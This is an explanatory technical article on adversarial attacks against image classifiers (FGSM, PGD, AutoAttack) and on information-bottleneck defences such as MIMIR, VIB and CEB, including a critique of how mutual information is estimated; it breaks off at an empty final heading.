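# Adversarial robustness from mutual-information objectives in masked image modelling

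## What are adversarial attacks, masked image modelling and mutual information?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. In image classification, changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier wrong on most images. The standard defence is to train the classifier on attacked images. Newer work starts earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns general features from images without labels. In masked image modelling, a common form of pretraining, the model fills in hidden parts of images. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) attack the images at this stage and penalise the mutual information between the attacked image and the model's internal features. This mutual information is roughly how much information the features carry about the attacked image.

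### Adversarial examples and the budget

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. With 8 bits per number, each number ranges from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these numbers by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1, which is why researchers write the size of an attack as a fraction such as 8/255.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition. Take a classifier that computes a score $g_k(x)$ for every class $k$ and picks the highest, and an image $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$. A second image $z$ is an adversarial example if

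$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The difference $\delta = z - x$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the image. A budget on this norm limits how much each number can change but lets the attacker change all of them at once.

At a budget of 8/255, a red, green or blue value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 may fall to 242 but can rise only to 255, the maximum for a valid image. Attacks enforce this limit by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

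*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. In this model, a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ shifts the sum by about 96 times the average weight size. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is above 4,700. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions cancel on average.

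A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the training data, architecture and weights, and can query the model without limit. They also consider an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it.

### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

Training a network means computing a loss, a number that is high when the answers are wrong, and then the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which to change them. An attacker can use the same machinery with the weights held fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

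$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number moves by the whole budget. At 8/255, our red value of 120 becomes 128 if the gradient there is positive and 112 if it is negative. With a large budget of 0.25, this single step raised one type of network's error rate on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

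One big step works best if the loss rises in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget, and in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the budget and repeat

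$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. With steps of 2/255, a red value that started at 120 and received a random push to 123 might go to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. If the gradient changes sign because other pixels have moved in the meantime, the value turns back. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

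That conjecture depends on informative gradients and well-chosen settings. Croce and Hein identify two weak points in ordinary PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns the true class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which doesn't change its decisions. On one CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero until Croce and Hein scaled the scores back down. This is an example of gradient obfuscation, in which misleading gradients make a model look robust, and it is important in the history of information-based defences.

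Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two of the four are automatic forms of PGD. These begin with a step of twice the budget, check progress at set points, halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss or if the best result has stalled, and resume from the best image found so far. One form keeps the cross-entropy. The other replaces it with a ratio of score differences,

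$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

in which $z_i$ is now the score of class $i$, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the rescaling trick no longer helps. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, where PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. Square, the fourth, uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and works from the model's output scores alone.

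An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. The table shows why, using two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested. It gives the share of test images that each classified correctly, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for classifier A and 0.031, nearly the same, for classifier B.

| Attack | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 93.52% | 79.28% |
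| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Automatic PGD, score ratio | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.00% | 18.50% |

Classifier A has no robustness, although it would have looked like a very strong defence if tested only with the cross-entropy attack. Classifier B resists FAB completely but not the other attacks. Its robust accuracy against all four attacks combined is lower than against any one of them, because different attacks succeed on different images. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein still present AutoAttack as a minimum test, because a new defence may have a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits.

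### Adversarial training and its costs

Mądry and colleagues write the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation of each image that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which finds the weights that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice the trainer runs PGD against the current weights on each batch of images, then updates the weights as usual on the attacked batch. A weak attack in the inner loop gives a poor defence. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no resistance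 to PGD.

The procedure takes much more compute than normal training because each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. With seven steps, each weight update takes about eight such passes instead of one.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. A wide residual network, a convolutional design, reached 95.2% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 after normal training. After training against seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, its natural accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from this work, robust accuracy was 44.04%, a much smaller drop than for some other models they tested. Adversarial training has remained effective under stronger attacks, but a classifier that fails on more than half of attacked images is far from secure. Network size also matters,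 because small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and put every image in the same class, although they could learn the task from unmodified images.

### Vision transformers and the masked autoencoder

Xu and colleagues aim their defence mainly at vision transformers (ViTs), for which these drawbacks are even greater. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. The sequence also includes one extra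 vector, the class token.

The sequence then passes through a stack of identical layers. In each layer, self-attention replaces every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, using weights it computes from those vectors. A small network then processes each result separately. After the last layer, a classification layer takes the final state of the class token as input. The base model, ViT-B, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Robustness studies also use the smaller ViT-S and ViT-T.

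Convolutional networks are designed to treat neighbouring pixels as related, while a ViT must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. They matched or overtook them only after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images. Adding an attack to every training step of a model that needs this much data takes a lot of compute, which makes a less compute-intensive form of pretraining attractive.

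The masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, is such a form. It picks 75% of the patches at random and removes them, which leaves 49 of 196. The encoder, a ViT, processes only those 49. Next the method fills each gap in the sequence with a mask token, a single learned vector that means "a patch is missing here", and adds position embeddings so that every token has a place. A small decoder, also a transformer, takes the complete sequence and predicts the pixels of every patch. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches,

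$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{p\,|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $p$ the count of numbers in a patch, $x_i$ the true patch and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction. After pretraining the decoder has done its work and the user throws it away. The encoder gets a new classification layer, and fine-tuning trains the two together on complete, labelled images.

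The high masking ratio is essential. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a model could fill a single gap by extending the lines and textures around it. With three quarters of the image hidden, it needs some representation of objects and scenes. BERT, the language model that made this kind of training popular, hides about 15% of its input. Masking also reduces computation because the large encoder processes only a quarter of the patches. He and colleagues report pretraining three or more times faster than with mask tokens in the encoder. Their ViT-Large reached 82.5% natural accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) when trained on ImageNet from scratch, and 84.9% when it started from MAE weights and had a quarter as many epochs of supervised training.

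### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\log_2\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} .$$

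It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it is the same in both directions.

In a toy example, there are four equally likely images, showing a cat or a dog on a light or dark background. The image $X$ has 2 bits of entropy, and the label $Y$, the animal, has 1 bit. Features $T$ that record only the animal share 1 bit of information with the image and 1 bit with the label. Features that record only the background also share 1 bit with the image, but none with the label. If the features identify the animal correctly nine times in ten and err at random otherwise, they share about 0.53 bits with the label. Nobody can list these probabilities for real images and networks, so practical methods use estimates of mutual information or substitutes such as HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence.

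Processing cannot create information. If $T$ is computed from $X$ alone, then $I(Y;T) \le I(X;Y)$: the features cannot hold more about the label than the image did. This is the data processing inequality, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, use it to set up the trade-off that gives the information bottleneck its name. Good features should keep what predicts the target and drop the rest of the input. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, who proposed the principle, compare it to speech: a transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound recording and loses none of the words. Their objective is to choose the features that minimise

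$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for losing information about the target. At $\beta = 0$ the best features carry no information, and as $\beta$ grows they keep more detail. In the four-image example, with $\beta = 2$, the candidates score as follows.

| What the features record | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
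| Animal only | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Background only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Some papers attach $\beta$ to the other term. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) minimise $-I(Z;Y) + \beta I(Z;X)$, where $Z$ is the features, so a larger $\beta$ there means more compression.

### Less of the input, less of the attack?

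An adversarial perturbation is part of the input but doesn't help a classifier find the true label, so it seems like content that a bottleneck should remove. Masked pretraining has no labels, but the clean image can take their place. Xu and colleagues reason that if a model rebuilds the clean image from an attacked one, its features must encode the clean image without the perturbation.

The data processing inequality gives the idea some support. The encoder computes its features $z$ from the attacked image $x + \delta$ and from nothing else about $x$ or $\delta$, so

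$$I(\delta; z) \le I(x+\delta; z).$$

Reducing the right-hand side of the inequality lowers the upper bound on how much information the features can hold about the attack. It lowers the same bound for the clean image, and the inequality does not determine which of the two the features lose information about. A low bound may not be low enough, because naming one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, so a perturbation can cause a misclassification through very little information. Mutual information also does not depend on distance, since any one-to-one recoding of the pixels leaves it unchanged, whereas the attacker's budget limits only distance. So if a model's features carry less information about the input, do they also carry less about the attack, and does the classifier make fewer mistakes as a result?

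## How can the information between an image and its features be measured?

A method that penalises mutual information must measure it and compute its gradient so that training can reduce it. The definition requires the joint probability density of the image and its features, which is infeasible to estimate from samples in so many dimensions. Splitting the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into just two bins gives $2^{3072}$ cells, a 925-digit number, while the training set has only 50,000 images. More images would not solve the problem, because the exact mutual information is of no use for most networks.

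### Infinite or constant

Suppose the input is a single number $x$, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the feature is $t = x/2$. If we cut both ranges into $n$ equal intervals, the feature's interval tells us exactly which interval $x$ is in, which is worth $\log_2 n$ bits. For continuous variables, mutual information is the least upper bound over all such ways of cutting up the two ranges:

$$I(X;T) = \sup_{\mathcal{P},\mathcal{Q}} I\big([X]_{\mathcal{P}};[T]_{\mathcal{Q}}\big).$$

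Since $n$ can be as large as we like, the mutual information is infinite.

The information is also infinite in deep networks. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove this for continuous inputs and almost every choice of weights. Their theorem covers networks whose activation function (the non-linear function each neuron applies) is smooth and always increasing, such as tanh, and also the leaky ReLU. A lemma in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) requires only that the network be continuous and that its input and features be continuous variables. It can therefore apply to vision transformers, whose usual activation function, GELU, is not always increasing. With the plain ReLU, the information can be finite, because the function turns every negative value into zero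 and the features may then take only a few distinct values. Otherwise, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, a deterministic network can keep the whole input in arbitrarily fine variations of its features, even when later layers have fewer neurons.

Digital images are not continuous, so the information in their features is finite. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, and its features cannot hold more than that. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) treats finite inputs as the realistic case for a computer. But the information is then usually constant. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network with strictly increasing activation functions gives different inputs different features for all but a negligible set of weights. The features therefore identify the input, and $I(X;T)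 = H(X)$ whatever the network has learned. For 50,000 equally likely training images, that is 15.6 bits before and after training. Amjad and Geiger add that the value can change only when the features of two images become identical or stop being identical. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so gradient descent cannot optimise it.

Researchers had reported that information about the input fell during training, but they had rounded each neuron's output into bins before computing the mutual information. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller bins, the curve of information over training flattened out at the logarithm of the number of inputs. The reported fall was an estimation error, but it reflected a real change in the features, which were becoming more similar for inputs of the same class and so landing in the same bins.

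Adding Gaussian noise to every neuron makes the true mutual information finite. The noise also makes nearby features hard to tell apart, so the information falls as features cluster. Estimating it is difficult because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. In one experiment, the theoretical guarantee required four billion samples, but Goldfeld and colleagues used four million after checking that more made no difference.

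### What random masking changes

A masked autoencoder hides patches at random, so its encoder is not strictly deterministic, but this randomness does not make the information between an image and its features finite. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) study dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They prove that with on/off masks of any distribution, the information about a continuous input is infinite, or zero if the masks block every path through the network. The same reasoning applies to patches, because once the mask is fixed, the visible pixels pass through a deterministic network. Multiplying the neurons' outputs by continuous noise, such as Gaussian noise, does give a finite value.

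For digital images, masking lowers the maximum. The 49 visible patches of a 224 × 224 image take up 301,056 bits, compared with 1,204,224 for all 196. But this reduction is the same for any masked autoencoder, with or without an information penalty. Masking also leaves the constant unchanged, since a quarter of a photograph is normally enough to distinguish it from the rest of the dataset.

### Similarities instead of probabilities

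Amjad and Geiger suggest several ways out, one of which is to replace mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. Xu and colleagues do this. (Some earlier defences minimise an upper bound on the information instead.) They try two substitutes, and both start from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. Theirs is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$\kappa(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

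which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how far apart two items can be and still count as similar. For a batch of $N$ attacked images, the matrix $K_x$ holds the similarity of every pair of images, and $K_z$ holds the similarity of every pair of feature vectors. Neither requires a probability density.

The first substitute is the matrix-based Rényi entropy, which Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012) introduced in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*. It divides a similarity matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result are never negative and add up to 1, so the method treats them as if they were probabilities:

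$$H_\alpha(K) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^{\alpha}\Big).$$

As the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues. If no two items in the batch are similar, every eigenvalue is $1/N$ and the entropy is at its maximum, $\log_2 N$. If all the items look the same, it is zero. For the joint entropy, the method multiplies the two matrices entry by entry (written $\circ$), so a pair counts as similar only if both the images and their features are similar. The substitute for mutual information is then

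$$I_\alpha = H_\alpha(K_x) + H_\alpha(K_z) - H_\alpha(K_x \circ K_z).$$

For a batch of 512 images, the matrix-based measure of mutual information cannot exceed 9 bits. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues note that it differs from the usual definition of Rényi mutual information. They also show that the eigenvalues used to compute it converge at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the data, which is an advantage for images, but their limits depend on the kernel. *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (Yu, Yu and Príncipe, 2021) derived the gradient of this measure, which made it usable as a training penalty.

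The second substitute is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Xu and colleagues estimate it from a batch as

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\operatorname{tr}\big(K_x H K_z H\big), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by $H$ on both sides subtracts the average similarities. HSIC is high when pairs of images that are more alike than average also have features that are more alike than average. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), who used it for an earlier defence in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, divide by $(N-1)^2$ instead of $N^2$. For a batch of 512 this raises the value by only 0.4%, but for two images it makes it four times as large.

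### A batch of two images

Both measures can be calculated by hand for two images. If the images have similarity $a$ and their features have similarity $b$, the HSIC formula reduces to $(1-a)(1-b)/4$. Dividing a two-by-two similarity matrix with off-diagonal entry $k$ by its trace gives a matrix with eigenvalues $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$.

Suppose that the two images have similarity $a = 0.2$ and their feature vectors have similarity $b = 0.1$. HSIC is then $0.8 \times 0.9 / 4 = 0.18$. For the matrix-based measure, in the limit of order 1, the entropy is 0.971 bits for the images and 0.993 bits for the features. The joint matrix has off-diagonal entries of $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ and an entropy of almost 1 bit, so the measure is about $0.971 + 0.993 - 1 \approx 0.96$ bits. If training raises the similarity of the feature vectors to 0.9, HSIC falls to 0.02 and the matrix-based measure to 0.28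 bits.

| | Image similarity | Feature similarity | HSIC | Matrix-based measure | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features far apart | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.96 bits | 1 bit |
| Features close together | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Features far apart, both kernels three times as wide | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.009 | 0.25 bits | 1 bit |

Both penalties fall when different images get similar features. Neither compares an image with its own attacked version, since the batch contains only attacked versions. A network can therefore lower either penalty without becoming less sensitive to perturbations, and the reconstruction loss has to make the network keep the content of the clean image.

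The last column gives the true mutual information if the two images are equally likely. It is 1 bit in every row, because the features always differ and so reveal which image went in. With a fixed kernel width, a network can get from the first row to the second by dividing all its features by about 4.7, and the next layer can undo this by multiplying them by the same number. The third row uses the same network and images as the first but a different $\sigma$, and HSIC is 20 times smaller.

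The width is therefore part of the penalty's definition. Yu and colleagues set it from the data by averaging the distances from each sample to its ten nearest neighbours, then averaging the results over all samples. If a network shrinks its features, this width shrinks in proportion and the similarities stay the same, so rescaling does not lower the penalty. Xu and colleagues give no value or rule for the width $\sigma$ where they define their two measures, so their definitions leave open whether shrinking the features would lower the penalty.

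### A fall in HSIC is not a fall in bits

HSIC has no unit, and it cannot exceed 1 when computed with a kernel that never exceeds 1. The centred matrices $HK_xH$ and $HK_zH$ each have no negative eigenvalues and a trace of at most $N$, so the trace of their product is at most $N^2$, and the formula divides that trace by $N^2$. The HSIC term in the loss therefore cannot exceed its weight, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.00001 in their main experiments.

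HSIC can rank two cases in the opposite order from mutual information. In the first case, a batch has 512 images, and the kernel similarity is zero between any two images and between their features. The features identify the image, so the mutual information is 9 bits, while HSIC is $511/512^2$, or about 0.002. In the second case, the batch has 256 copies each of two very different images, and the features show only which of the two each image is. The mutual information is then only 1 bit, but HSIC is 0.25.

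Xu and colleagues plot HSIC during pretraining, with and without their penalty, and interpret the lower curve as a decrease in mutual information. But the curve shows only that the similarities among features follow the similarities among images less closely, which could still help a classifier. Unlike kernel measures such as HSIC, mutual information does not depend on distance, so it cannot distinguish a robust network from a fragile one that carries the same information, as Amjad and Geiger show with small examples. They attribute the successes of earlier bottleneck training to changes such as added noise or a replaced objective, not to the information bottleneck principle itself, and suggest that it may be better to design penalties directly for the properties one wants.

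### How far can estimates be trusted?

Different estimators can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Adilova and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with continuous dropout noise, so that the true information was finite. Their estimator showed information about the input clearly falling during training, but binning did not. The activation function also affects the result. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested five activation functions with binning and saw the standard measure fall only for tanh. They used binning despite its known errors because they wanted only relative trends and the alternatives were too slow and unstable to run throughout training.

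Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, asked whether features with little information about the input also form tight clusters. They trained about 500 networks with built-in noise on five datasets, and measured clustering as the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes. Goldfeld and colleagues had found that information falls as clusters tighten, but the new experiments mostly showed the opposite. Among networks trained with an explicit information penalty, those whose features carried more information had tighter clusters, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between information and relative spread on the training data. Among networks with dropout noise, the correlation was weaker (−0.46), and its sign depended on the training setup (−0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three setups).

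Information can be low because features form tight clusters or because noise is strong, but only tight clusters bring features of the same class together. Adilova and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use information and clustering interchangeably to measure how good a network's features are. They add that estimates in high dimensions, including their own, can be highly sensitive to the choice of estimator. They did not test HSIC or the matrix-based measure, both of which use distances between features and are therefore closer to measures of clustering than to a count of bits.

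## What happened when information bottlenecks were tried as a defence?

Researchers first tried the information bottleneck as a defence in image classifiers trained on labels, without masking. In early results, networks trained without attacked images appeared to match or beat adversarially trained ones in robustness, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Most of this robustness later disappeared under stronger attacks.

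### Charging the network for information

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the information finite by adding noise. In their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), the encoder gives each feature a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that depend on the image, then draws the feature at random from the Gaussian distribution with those values. A classifier $q$ predicts the label from the features $z$. The loss is

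$$L_{\text{VIB}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|z)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over images, the KL divergence between each image's feature distribution and a standard Gaussian equals the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ plus the divergence between the overall feature distribution and the same Gaussian. A divergence is never negative, so this average is an upper bound on the mutual information that gradient descent can lower.

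For one feature, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A feature with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ is pure noise and has no penalty. With $\mu=2$ the penalty is 2.9 bits, and if the network also cuts the noise to $\sigma=0.1$, it rises to 5.5 bits. The penalty therefore discourages the network from moving an image's features away from zero and from fixing them precisely. Alemi and colleagues reasoned that small, idiosyncratic perturbations would not easily pass through such a noisy channel.

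On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, VIB cut the error rate on unmodified images from 1.38% to 1.13%. It also improved accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign attack and under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. VIB networks resisted the Carlini and Wagner attack surprisingly well even with $\beta$ close to zero, when the penalty on information almost disappears. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the classifier, so compression cannot explain all of the gain.

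"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" (VIB) trained a VIB network on ImageNet features from an existing classifier. The network reached 80.12% natural accuracy with about 45 bits per image, against 78.87% with over 10,000 bits when $\beta$ was zero. Attacks that tried to get 30 images labelled "soccer ball" always succeeded on the undefended networks, but only 17 succeeded on the VIB network. The other 13 still produced a wrong label, so the real gain was that the perturbations had to be larger, on average 6.7 times as long as for a comparable network without the bottleneck.

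### Pulling features towards a class average

VIB charges for all information about the image, including the information that identifies its class. The two parts add up:

$$I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).$$

The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) charges only for the last term, the information about the image beyond its class. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) motivates this with the hypothesis that networks generalise poorly to changed inputs partly because they retain too much information about the training data. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, use the loss

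$$L_{\text{CEB}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|z)\big] + e^{-\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|y)\big)\Big].$$

Each class has its own Gaussian $q(z|y)$ with a learned mean $\mu_y$, and all the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If $f(x)$ is the network's output before noise is added, the second term for one image is $e^{-\rho}\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2/2$. So CEB adds noise to the last layer before the classifier and pulls each image's features towards the mean of its class, more strongly when $\rho$ is smaller. Fischer and Alemi switch the noise off at test time.

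Of 25 CEB wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\rho$, those with $\rho$ below 1 learned nothing. The others reached between 93.9% and 95.1% accuracy on unattacked images, about the same as an undefended network, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached only 87.3%. Under 20-step PGD, every CEB network with $\rho$ from 1 to 4 was more accurate than the adversarially trained one at most attack budgets, although no CEB network had trained on attacked images.

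In hindsight, some details look like warning signs. The CEB networks had no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features, and similar CEB networks that did have it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the same type of attack. Under a PGD attack that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, even the undefended network scored 66%, against 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new attack, but the attack may instead have worked badly on networks without adversarial training.

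### Accuracy that no classifier could have

Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, retrained VIB and CEB networks and tested them with stronger attacks. They began on MNIST with the one-step attack at budgets up to 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5. The classifier then can't tell the images apart and will be right about one time in ten. The VIB networks scored well above that, so the attack had missed perturbations that would have fooled them, and their measured accuracy was partly due to the attack's weakness.

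Next they used PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.2, restarting from new random points. As the number of restarts grew, the accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero. At a budget of 0.1, the VIB networks were less robust than the undefended network when the attack used enough restarts.

Restarts matter because an adversarial perturbation can exist even if the gradient rarely leads to it. Suppose an attack on an image succeeds from 5% of starting points. A single run will probably fail, and the image will count as robust. Ten independent runs will all fail 60% of the time, but a hundred will all fail only 0.6% of the time.

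On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting. Under 20-step PGD with one start, some undefended networks scored higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. The undefended networks had no mechanism that could explain such robustness, so the score showed that the attack was unreliable. The researchers then combined three attacks at a budget of 8/255:

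- automatic PGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps and 5 restarts
- automatic PGD on the score ratio, with 100 steps and 5 restarts
- MultiTargeted, which attacks the score margin between the true class and other classes, with 200 steps and 10 restarts.

Every undefended network's accuracy fell to zero. The accuracy of the CEB networks varied widely by seed, and the best one kept 15.8%. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% under AutoAttack. Korshunova and colleagues used a smaller network and less data augmentation than Fischer and Alemi, so their results are not a re-test of the original models. But the results show that CEB does not reliably make networks robust, and that the kind of attack used in 2020 can greatly overstate robustness.

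The researchers also plotted the loss of their best CEB network around several test images. Adversarially trained networks usually have smooth loss surfaces with a visible slope. The CEB network's surface was not smooth, and it was largely flat, which gave PGD little gradient to follow. The bottleneck loss does not penalise mistakes on nearby images, so the network can place its decision boundary close to the training images and still score well.

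A toy problem suggests that compression may not even select the safest feature. Korshunova and colleagues generated points with two features. The sign of the first always matched the label, and its size ranged up to 10. The sign of the second matched 90% of the time, and its size never exceeded 1. The first feature's sign, a single bit, is enough for perfect classification, so an ideal bottleneck would discard the second feature. The VIB classifier used both, and an attacker could fool it by shifting the second feature by 1. The researchers could not tell whether the optimiser, the approximate loss or the conflict between the loss's two terms caused this.

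### Testing for obfuscated gradients

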